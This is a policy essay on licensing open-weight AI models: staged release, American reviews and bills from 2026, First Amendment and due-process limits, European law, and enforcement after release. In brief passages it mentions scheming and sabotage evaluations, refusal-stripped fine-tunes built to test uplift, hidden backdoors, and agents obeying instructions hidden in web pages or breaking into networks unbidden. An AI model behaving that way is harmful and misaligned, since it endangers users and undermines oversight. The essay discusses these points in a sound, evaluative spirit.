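The earlier cost figures allow a rough comparison for models. Suppose one in ten late applications concerns a model that would add 0.3 points to the yearly probability of a $1 trillion disaster, and that refusing a licence would prevent 30% of that added risk. Refusal would then avoid an expected loss of $900 million. For every ten late applications, counting silence as approval therefore costs $900 million, while counting it as refusal makes nine harmless models wait. The two rules cost the same if each wait costs $100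 million, and counting silence as refusal is better if each wait costs less.

In the earlier example, compliance and delay together cost $105 million, so neither rule is clearly better on these figures. But officials probably take longest over the models that worry them, so late applications are unlikely to be a random sample. If one in five of these late models were dangerous instead of one in ten, silence should count as refusal unless each wait costs more than $225 million.

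Both rules also create bad incentives. If silence means approval, a developer gains by sending a small office more documents than it can review in time. If silence means refusal, officials can block a model without giving reasons or taking responsibility, and the developer has no decision to appeal.

Officials could use different rules for different kinds of access. If they do not respond to an application, the developer might be allowed to offer the model through its own servers, where it can still switch the model off, but not to publish the weights. The developer could then go straight to court over the weights while earning some income from the hosted model.

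### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release applies the same distinction by widening access step by step and leaving the irreversible step for last. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes in detail how this could work. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, wrote it after publishing the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company proposes to choose the most open form of access that the evidence supports at each step, and to use what it learns when deciding on the next.

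| Form of access | Who gets it | Purpose | Can the company withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early hosted access | Selected defenders | Find weaknesses and repair systems before the public has the model | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | Build tools that detect and block attacks | Yes |
| White-box access, which lets people inspect the model's internal workings | Vetted safety researchers | Learn why safeguards fail and what the model can do at its worst | Only if the weights stay on the company's computers |
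| Monitored public access | Anyone | See how people try to misuse the model | Yes |
| Published weights | Anyone | Use, study and change the model independently | No |

The order is not fixed, and a model may never reach the last step. A model the company holds back can become safer to release as defences improve. Thinking Machines compares early access for defenders with the software industry's practice of telling a supplier about a flaw privately, so that the supplier can fix it before it is announced. Anthropic did something similar in April when it gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model.

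Hosted fine-tuning, the least familiar step, lets customers train the model with their own data and methods while the weights stay on the provider's computers. The provider can watch for misuse and close accounts. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service called Tinker, says this captures most of the benefits of openness. The claim is fair for a company that wants to adapt a model to its own products, but much less convincing for users who need privacy or independence from a supplier.

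White-box access risks a leak like that of Meta's first LLaMA model. Unless researchers work on the developer's machines, officials should treat granting this access as nearly equivalent to publication.

The company's assessment of Inkling suggests what evidence it would rely on. Its staff tested both models on weapons and hacking tasks, on direct requests for harmful content, and on harmful prompts in 17 languages paired with harmless ones that looked similar. Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company also made fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests, and found that they offered no new help with weapons or hacking compared with existing open models.

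That last test was lighter than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss because it removed the models' refusals without adding training in biology or hacking. Thinking Machines says its two models are not the most capable at the frontier. Its conclusion is plausible for them, but the same evidence would be too weak for a stronger model. The conclusion also relies on a comparison with models that people can already download, a standard that would let risk rise gradually from one release to the next. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

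The company has not yet answered the hardest questions its proposal raises: what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, what should halt a release, and how to measure whether society is ready. A developer acting voluntarily can work these out as it goes, but a licensing office could not, because applicants must know in advance what would qualify them to move from monitored access to publishing weights.

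Monitored access is also limited evidence of safety, because it mostly reveals what careless people attempt while someone is watching, and a patient attacker can wait for the weights. Three months without incident on the company's servers should therefore count for less than a good worst-case test. The better reason for delaying the release of the weights is to give defenders time to prepare.

The time available for a staged release is limited. If each of the four hosted stages took 30 days and none overlapped, the weights would come out after four months. AISI estimates that by then, other developers' open models could be as good at hacking as the best closed models were at the start. Running several stages at once would shorten the process, as would ending a stage early if defenders have stopped finding anything new. A small developer without its own servers could use a hosting company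 for the monitored stages, though this adds a cost that a direct release would avoid.

### The American reviews of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Anthropic had announced in April that its new Mythos model was exceptionally capable at hacking, and much of the order concerns cybersecurity. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order directs agencies to prioritize defending military and civilian government systems.

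The order also directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for reviewing new models, under which developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). According to BGR's slightly more precise account, the government gets those 30 days before other trusted partners receive early access, so the wait before a public launch could be longer.

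Participation was to be voluntary, and the order was not to be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An analysis in Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fable 5 was the publicly available version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, calls the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, presumably because it could not reliably tell which of them were foreigners.

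The legal basis was doubtful, according to an essay on a Harvard Law Review blog. Under the "deemed export" theory, giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. But a foreigner with an account has only potential access to answers the model has not yet produced, and the department's export-control bureau has said that potential access does not count as an export. The department might instead have placed the models on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule that the bureau rescinded in May 2025.

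Next, on 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 and said that, at the government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would have access at first. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the government vetted these partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the restriction "bad news" and said the company had been planning a general launch. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general launch.

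The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it. It was still secret on 10 September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions*. Conner could not establish which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, or whether a participating developer may share its model with foreign governments.

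The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models from American developers, which is the gap MacCarthy criticises. This is possibly because it covers only models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, and most open models are some months behind. But that would be a reason to exempt any weaker model, open or closed, and not an open model that had caught up.

The administration went further in early December, when a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

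### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the programme is voluntary "in name only". It grants that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it. The government had forced Anthropic's models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to agree to a request two weeks later.

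Some conservatives read the events the same way. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, describes an involuntary "licensing/preapproval regime". In June, Transformer published a verdict calling it the "worst version" of licensing because the government acted arbitrarily and after the fact.

The administration says it has imposed no such requirement. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House's text of the order, Trump presents the policy as continued deregulation, credits growth in AI to the removal of his predecessor's constraints, and says he will not stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". On this view, OpenAI cooperated with a reasonable request about a powerful new tool, and Anthropic's case was about exports.

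The administration has the better legal argument, since no rule required OpenAI to wait and a court might well have rejected an attempt to force it to. But the critics seem closer to the truth about how the decision worked in practice. A company is not choosing freely if it believes the government can remove its product within days on a legal theory that would take months to challenge. The evidence for this is still only two cases, and it does not show what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

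The stronger objection is about procedure. The developers in these cases had no published standard, no obvious way to appeal, and no deadline apart from the 30 days. The government was also in a separate legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the June controls reflected a real danger or a grudge. The Center for American Progress thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but fears that a president could use the system to give one political party early access to a model, or to hold back a competitor of a company the president's family had invested in. Published reasons and a quick appeal would not prevent all such abuse, but they would make it much harder to hide.

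The centre wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, including open-weight ones, with compulsory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Stratfor expects limits on release and export to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

Export controls like those of 12 June would have done little about open weights, because foreigners would have kept the copies they already had. A limited preview would work for an open-weight model as long as the partners used it on the developer's servers. Review before release is therefore the part of the American practice that suits open models, but they are reportedly exempt from it.

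### The bills before Congress

Three bills would give federal review a basis in law. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and later a discussion draft. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act.

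All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, as Hashim and colleagues explain. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who tests the models and what can stop a release.

| Bill | Who tests | What can stop a release | Binding federal safety standards |
|---|---|---|---|
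| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Lack of prior approval | Approval is itself compulsory |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Failure to meet the standards, or a decision by the Commerce Secretary that the danger is unacceptable | Yes |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | A government decision to block a dangerous model | No |

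Hashim and colleagues describe only the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, and they think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Under the other two bills, a developer that has met its obligations could presumably publish unless officials stepped in. The difference may be small for a cautious developer, but it is large when officials are overworked, because their delays would hold up releases under MONITOR but not under FRONTIER.

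The FRONTIER Act has changed since Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, announced it in July with Trahan as a co-sponsor. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says that version set duties that varied with the developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports, under uniform national standards. The July version grew out of the longer Great American AI Act draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. Without binding safety standards, officials who blocked a model under the revised bill would have to explain from scratch why it was too dangerous, and courts would have little to judge the decision against.

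*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would override state AI laws and combine a duty of care with a federal power to block unsafe models. A duty of care is a general obligation to take reasonable precautions. It is flexible, but a developer may not learn what counts as reasonable until a regulator or court judges the release, which for open weights could be after the harm has occurred.

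The other is a draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers and that Politico published on 16 October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the July version of FRONTIER and might even make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. A new law could do this if it replaced broad, uncertain powers with narrow ones. That would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. But Anthropic had just experienced the use of broad powers, so its interest in clear limits was understandable as well as commercial.

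The courts will matter under any of these bills. The SAFE AI sponsors promise due process, and their announcement mentions civil penalties, but it does not set out an appeals procedure. A regulator inside the Commerce Department, which applied the June export controls, would answer to a secretary whom the president can dismiss. Moving the present reviews into a statute would therefore do little to reduce the risk of favouritism unless developers could quickly get an independent judge to review a refusal. The First Amendment may also require such a review.

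The timing in the SAFE AI draft is also a problem. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months later. Even if it became law in January 2027, those measures would not apply until mid-2028. If AISI's estimate of the lag holds, open models will match today's best closed models at hacking by July 2027. For the following year, the government would have an emergency power but no settled standards for using it.

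None of the bills is likely to pass in its present form. This Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse, and Democrats will control the next one. That probably helps the bills' sponsors, but only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

### Whether the SAFE AI Act would end open releases

Critics claim that the SAFE AI draft would end open releases. This is better understood as a prediction about the effects of the draft's general rules, since neither the sponsors' announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' account of the draft mentions a ban on publishing weights or a separate rule for open models. Three of the general rules could have that effect.

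The first is the requirement to meet government safety standards. If officials based these standards on a model's capabilities or the risk it adds, an open model could pass the same test as a closed one, with a worst-case version tested in place of the released model. If they required developers to monitor users, repair faults after release or switch the model off, no open-weight model could comply. The effect on open releases therefore depends mostly on standards that officials would write after the law passed.

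The second is liability. The draft would hold developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as an AI agent breaking into a company's network while carrying out a harmless task. The developer of a hosted model can limit this risk by supervising its agents and withdrawing a faulty version, but the developer of an open-weight model might face claims over copies that strangers had altered and were running years later. Few companies would release weights on those terms, and a small one might find no insurer. Much of this problem would be removed by limiting liability to faults already present in the published version, or by passing responsibility to whoever made a substantial change, though the latter rule would be hard to enforce against anonymous users.

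The emergency power could also restrict open models more than hosted ones, although its wording treats all models alike. An official who allows a hosted model can still halt it later, but an open release cannot be undone. Because officials will expect to be blamed if a release goes wrong, they will tend to refuse in doubtful cases. The burden of proof and the duty to give reasons therefore matter more for open weights than for anything else the regulator would handle.

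The draft could therefore discourage many open releases that are not dangerous, though its provisions do not amount to a ban. Weaker models might be unaffected if the trigger excludes them. The sponsors could answer most of the criticism by stating which duties apply to a developer after it releases a model's weights, and they still have time to do so. Beyer said in November that they were seeking comments from experts before finishing the text.

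## Free speech and other legal limits on licensing weights

All three bills before Congress would let the government stop a developer from publishing weights. If one became law, a developer could ask a court to strike it down. The developer would probably rely first on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". American courts have not settled whether weights count as speech. Even if weights are not speech, other rules about agencies' powers and fair procedure would limit how a licence could work.

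### Why permission is harder to defend than punishment

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids a communication before it takes place, and a requirement to get a licence before publishing is one form. The leading case on such licensing schemes is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A Baltimore exhibitor had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland admitted the board would have approved the film but still convicted the exhibitor, and the Court reversed the conviction.

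The Court trusts censors less than prosecutors because a prosecutor must prove a case in court, while a licensing scheme makes the speaker ask permission first and stay silent while waiting. Censors are employed to censor, so they may care less about free expression than an independent judge would. If an appeal is slow or expensive, their decision is final in practice. Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case.

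The ruling also lets people challenge a licensing law that restricts expression even if they never applied for a licence and would easily have received one. Opponents of a weights law could therefore choose a sympathetic plaintiff, such as a university with a harmless model, and the government would have to defend the whole scheme.

This preference for later punishment conflicts with the main argument for licensing weights, which is that no penalty can bring the copies back. Courts have seldom accepted such an argument. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the ban. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the test from that case as "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The damage from publishing dangerous weights would easily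 count as irreparable, but it would be harder to show that it was direct and immediate, since it might come months later and depend on someone else's fine-tuning.

Mark and Scher describe one exception. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar material. Refusing a licence similarly loses its purpose once someone else publishes equivalent weights.

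However, Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a licence more leniently than an outright ban if it comes with procedural safeguards. Punishment after the fact also faces legal limits. A federal appeals court is reviewing a Minnesota law that makes AI companies strictly liable for "nudification", the creation of fake nude images. In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) writes that the case may settle what state of mind makes such a company liable.

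### Whether weights are speech

The dispute goes back to the 1990s export controls on encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused him permission to publish either the source code or a paper describing it. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Bernstein, reasoning that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations. It left open the status of object code, the 1s and 0s that a computer runs. The opinion has no legal force because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing.

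Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion about source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech. It still upheld an order against distributing the program, because the order targeted what the program did.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights are closer to object code because they instruct a machine and even a skilled engineer cannot learn much by reading them. It borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make every padlock a form of speech.

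Rozenshtein allows for exceptions when someone publishes weights to protest regulation, or when a restriction prevents people from using a model at all. He thinks the second case is rarely a problem because most people use hosted models. That argument is less convincing for a hospital that cannot send its records to a supplier. A university that publishes weights with a paper so others can study them would also have a stronger free speech claim than most companies, since Bernstein's code was part of an academic exchange.

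Paradis (2024) makes the opposing case in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Paradis classifies weights as data, separate from the algorithms that run on them. A language model's weights represent a large body of human writing, which people have selected and weighted to make the model describe the world in a certain way. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. The Supreme Court protects the editorial choices of those who compile other people's speech, and Paradis sees no reason to treat this kind of compilation differently. Like weights, the contents of a CD are unreadable without a machine. Barthold (2026) likewise argues in *AI + 1A* that the First Amendment protects a company's choices about training data and guardrails.

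The CD comparison shows that unreadability alone cannot be the test for whether weights are protected speech. But a CD reproduces a particular song, while a model produces text that nobody chose in advance, so Rozenshtein's view still seems more natural for most releases. Paradis limits the argument to language models and would give a model of protein folding only the protection that scientific data receives. On that view, a specialised biology model would be easier to license than a general chatbot.

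### A rule about what weights do

A court could avoid much of this dispute by asking what the law is aimed at. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) defended SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. It argued that the bill restricted weights because of the dangerous abilities weights provide, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such rules even for source code. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) similarly argued that distributing weights is conduct, not speech. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) is less confident and sees only a narrow path to federal regulation after a series of Supreme Court rulings.

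The answer determines how closely a judge would examine a licence. The last column of the table gives a rough forecast for a law that covers only models measured to have dangerous abilities.

| How the court sees the rule | Standard of review | What the government must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights are not speech | Rational basis | A legitimate aim and a rational link to it | The licence survives |
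| Weights are partly speech, but the rule targets their function | Intermediate scrutiny | An important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, and no more restriction than the aim needs | The licence probably survives |
| The rule restricts speech because of its content | Strict scrutiny | A compelling aim and a narrowly tailored rule | Uncertain |

The design of the tests could affect which row applies. Mark and Scher warn that a court might treat a test as a content-based restriction if the test judges a model by the text it writes. Biology tests usually do this, whereas a hacking test can measure whether the model breaks into a simulated network. The biology part of a licence might therefore face the stricter review, although it deals with the worse danger.

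A licensing law could survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching designated terrorist groups to resolve conflicts peacefully, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think that help with biological weapons would fit this precedent, but that some judges would find the risk of losing control over AI too speculative. The government would also have to show that the law restricted neither much more nor much less than its aim required. Evidence of marginal risk would be essential, because a judge would doubt a law that held back an American model no more dangerous than those already available to download.

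Lighter rules are easier to defend, but companies challenge those too. The developer xAI sued over a California law that requires companies to disclose information about their training data. In a March ruling quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the judge applied intermediate scrutiny and was not persuaded by xAI's claim that the information might be worthless to consumers. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, still consider it an open question whether such laws are constitutional.

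### The Freedman safeguards

Maryland lost because its procedure gave exhibitors too little protection. The Court allowed states to require advance submission of every film, which suggests that a licensing office could ask for test results from every model above a compute threshold, including harmless ones. But the Court limited the power to refuse a license. The table translates the Court's requirements into possible terms for a weights law, with illustrative time periods.

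| What the Court required | Where Maryland fell short | What a weights law could provide |
|---|---|---|
| The government carries the burden of proof | The exhibitor had to sue and persuade the judges | The office must prove that the model, or a version someone could feasibly make from it, exceeds a limit set by law |
| Officials grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed period | The board had no deadline | The office has 90 days from a complete application to do one or the other |
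| Any restraint before judgment is brief and only preserves the existing situation | The ban lasted as long as the appeal did | The weights stay private for up to 60 more days, while hosted access may continue |
| The courts give a prompt final decision | One case took four months to reach a first ruling and six on appeal | The trial court and the appeal court have 30 days each |

On this timetable, a dispute would last at most 150 days, or about five months. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, so the longest dispute would take about as long as that lag. At Maryland's pace, the same dispute would take at least nine months, and the model would be out of date by the time it ended.

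The deadline has to apply to the judgment itself. Three years after *Freedman*, in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Chicago's film ordinance because nothing guaranteed a prompt decision, even though local rules required a hearing within five days. A missed deadline would also be dangerous with weights, since the developer could publish them as soon as the restraint expired. The law should therefore let a judge briefly extend the restraint after finding that the government's evidence is strong.

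These requirements would change two arrangements discussed earlier. An office that missed its deadline would have to go to court to keep the weights private, rather than leave the developer to sue. It would also have to defend its safety margin in court by persuading a judge that a capable attacker could probably close the gap between a model's test score and the limit.

Mark and Scher note that courts do not require the full set of safeguards for content-neutral rules about the time, place or manner of speech, as in a Chicago case about permits for events in parks. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime rather than leaving them out and arguing that weights are not speech.

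The possible consequences support Vagle. If the government adopts the safeguards and courts later decide that weights are not speech, it will have spent some money on unnecessary lawsuits, perhaps three a year if it contests a fifth of 15 applications. If it omits the safeguards and courts decide that weights are speech, they could strike down the whole regime, and developers could publish dangerous models before Congress replaced it. Developers also benefit from a quick decision by a judge, whether or not weights are speech.

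Maryland's experience suggests that a licensing scheme can survive with these protections. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*, every other state that still censored films stopped within two years of the ruling, but Maryland rewrote its law and kept censoring them until 1981. Good procedure would not make every refusal lawful, though. Film boards could rely on obscenity, an established category of unprotected speech, but no such category exists for dangerous weights. Congress would have to define the danger that officials must prove, and a court that regarded weights as speech could still find the definition too broad.

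### Clear authority from Congress

Mark and Scher expect agency law to be a bigger obstacle to licensing than the First Amendment. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a federal plan that would have moved electricity generation away from coal. And since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute.

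A law that only told the Commerce Department to keep advanced AI safe would probably be too vague to support a ban on publishing weights. The statute should expressly authorize a named agency to impose such a ban, and specify which models are covered and what officials must find first. Existing laws are poor substitutes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, can write voluntary standards but cannot punish companies for ignoring them. The Defense Production Act helps the president secure scarce supplies, but weights are not scarce when anyone can copy them.

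The agency must also be able to justify its criteria, since courts reject rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". A judge might accept a safety margin for improvements after release if the agency had evidence for it, such as Kimi K3's progress, but perhaps not if the figure was a guess.

Issuing a significant federal rule can take up to eight months, with up to 90 days for White House review, 30 to 60 days for public comment and another 90 days for final review. Drafting the rule and answering the comments take additional time. For complex rules, the comment period alone may need to be 180 days. Approval for new application forms can take more than 200 days. By the time a test became official, open models might have passed the level it was meant to detect.

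Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt AI licensing from White House review and the usual comment process. Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause", and a court accepted this reason for pilot-licence security rules adopted in 2003, well over a year after the September 11 attacks. A complete exemption seems excessive for a regime that could block publication, because comments from small developers might reveal a badly designed test. Congress could instead set the risk limit in the statute and let the office update its tests after a 30-day comment period.

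### Notice and a hearing

The Constitution also guarantees due process, which generally means the government must provide notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker before it takes away something a person has a right to. Hoping to receive a licence does not create such a right. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to specify when a developer becomes entitled to a licence. For example, the law could require the office to license any model that passes the published tests.

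To give fair notice, a weights law should make clear whether each of these counts as publication:

- uploading a fine-tuned copy of a licensed model
- hosting a copy of someone else's weights
- giving the weights to a small group of researchers
- losing them to a thief

Without such definitions, thousands of hobbyists might not know whether they were breaking the law. A developer should also be able to rely on the tests in force when it applied, unless officials can show that a new danger has appeared.

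The timing of the hearing depends on how the developer releases the model. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia must give uninsured drivers a hearing before suspending their licences after an accident. Governments can act first in an emergency, as when they seize diseased food, so officials could probably halt a dangerous hosted model and hear the company afterwards. With open weights, only the initial decision has much effect, so the hearing has to come before a refusal. Mark and Scher also suggest that licences lapse unless the developer renews them, which would be useful mainly for hosted models.

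Officials must also avoid singling out one company without a reason. In 2000, the Supreme Court let a homeowner's claim proceed against an Illinois village that had demanded a 33-foot strip of land in return for a water connection but only 15 feet from others. Mark and Scher think developers would rarely win such claims if the office kept good records of why each model failed. They leave open whether the government might owe compensation to a developer whose finished model it refuses to license.

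### The same rule before a European court

A European court would begin with a weaker presumption against a licence. The European Convention on Human Rights expressly allows states to license cinemas and broadcasters. The European Court of Human Rights accepts some prior restraints, though it examines them very carefully. In *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), it found that Britain could not keep newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir, once the book was on sale in the United States. A developer could make a similar argument if equally capable weights were already public.

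If the EU adopted a licensing law, the Court of Justice could review its proportionality even if weights were not speech, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects the freedom to conduct a business. But the Court usually gives lawmakers wide discretion over complex economic and technical choices. In its 1990 judgment on hormones in livestock, it said it would overturn such a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. The Court looks more closely when a law seriously restricts a fundamental right, so whether weights count as speech would still matter.

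If weights are speech, an American judge would presume a licensing requirement invalid and make the government justify it, while a European judge would weigh it without that presumption. If weights are not speech, the American judge would need only a conceivable reason to uphold the requirement. The European judge could still consider whether compulsory testing would have been enough, and whether the burden on hospitals and small firms was disproportionate to the benefit.

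Slow court review might be a bigger problem in Europe. A lawsuit against an EU decision does not normally suspend it, so a refusal would stay in force unless the developer obtained an interim order. Judges would be reluctant to grant one, since publishing the weights would make the final judgment pointless. A European licensing law would therefore also need a short deadline for the courts to rule.

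## Enforcement after release and models from abroad

Once a model's weights are public, a regulator can no longer control the model, but it can still give orders to the people and companies that handle copies of it. Many of them also handle foreign models whose developers never applied for a licence, so these orders are a government's main way of dealing with models from abroad too.

### Points of control

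Several parties control different aspects of an open-weight model. According to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, the developer controls training, testing, documentation and the decision to release. A repository such as Hugging Face, which hosts model files, decides what to display about a model's origin, how to check uploads and whose access to restrict. A company that builds a product on the model decides which data and tools the product can reach, which actions need human approval and what to log. Cloud providers and users also have some control.

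| Who | What a regulator could order | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Take down its own copies, warn users and publish a corrected version | Every copy already downloaded |
| Hosting site | Remove the model and its known variants | Altered files, foreign sites and direct file-sharing |
| Cloud provider | Stop offering the model as a service, check large customers' identities and close accounts | Customers who conceal what they run, and anyone with suitable hardware |
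| Company that builds on the model | Switch to a safer version, restrict the product's tools and keep logs | Companies abroad, and people who run the model directly |
| User | Stop using the model, under threat of prosecution | Anyone who is anonymous, abroad or undeterred |

A hosting site can recognise an exact copy of a model by the file's digital fingerprint, but changing a single parameter gives the file a new fingerprint and leaves the model practically the same. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. An American order for Hugging Face to remove a model would also leave copies on ModelScope, which Alibaba runs. Removal still has some value, because casual users may give up, and those who keep looking can't be sure that a stranger's copy is free of tampering.

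Cloud providers matter most for the largest models, because few people own the machines needed to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. That is about the combined memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips, so in practice the model needs two standard servers with eight chips each. At $3 per chip-hour, anyone can rent both servers for about $48 an hour. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip, so control over cloud computing does much less to contain it.

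A cloud company that sells hosted access to a model can filter requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model does. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) says firms that provide access are often best placed to deal with misuse. This is probably true of everyday misuse, since most people find a hosted copy more convenient. A capable attacker would instead rent bare machines, where the provider does not normally inspect what customers run. Requiring inspection would take away the privacy that leads hospitals and law firms to choose open weights.

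Governments can already prosecute users for hacking or for building weapons, whatever tools they used. Making it a crime to possess certain weights would go much further. Officials could enforce such a law only by searching private computers, and the people most likely to obey it would be researchers and businesses with no harmful plans.

### Revocation and the duties that remain

If a government revokes a licence, the developer has to take down the official files, and hosting sites and cloud services within the country have to stop offering them, which makes new copies harder to find. Existing copies go on working, including those that lawful users depend on, and the law has to specify what should happen to them. An order to delete them would mostly end harmless uses, because lawful users such as hospitals would obey it and criminals would not. Such an order makes more sense where the model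 endangers the people who run it, for example through a hidden backdoor.

Releasing a corrected version of a model reduces accidents much more than deliberate misuse. Users of an AI agent that sometimes deletes the wrong files or obeys instructions hidden in a web page will want the fix, but people using a model to make a virus will not.

Some duties remain useful after release. A developer can report serious incidents it learns about, but it sees only a small part of what happens, so companies that host the model or build products on it should have to report incidents too. A developer that discovers a new danger can tell the regulator at once and warn users through hosting sites and a voluntary mailing list. The public warning may have to omit details that would help an attacker. Product builders could then have a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, to install a fix or switch off the affected feature.

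Duties to publish corrections should also end, perhaps two years after release, or a university would remain responsible for a model long after the team that built it had left.

### Whether release terms help

A developer can also try to control use through its release terms. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* notes that Meta's Llama terms include geographic and use-case restrictions, in addition to the limits on very large companies and on training other models. DeepSeek released its early models under a custom licence that restricted some uses, but has since moved to the MIT licence, a standard software licence that permits almost anything. An article in Lawfare notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the same licence. Both companies therefore have little contractual basis for objecting to misuse.

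Restrictive terms are still common elsewhere. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and found that 40 were not closed. Half of these counted as "open weights" and half as "weights available", a category whose terms may restrict use.

There is little public evidence that developers enforce such terms, and the known cases are not encouraging. After the first LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, Meta used copyright notices to have a download tool removed from GitHub, but the weights continued to circulate. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model for intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called the project unauthorised, but it could not withdraw the model.

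The legal basis for enforcement is also uncertain. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, told TechTarget that a file of weights is "basically data" and contains nothing copyrightable. If he is right, a developer may have to rely on contract law, and a person who got the weights from a third party may never have agreed to a contract.

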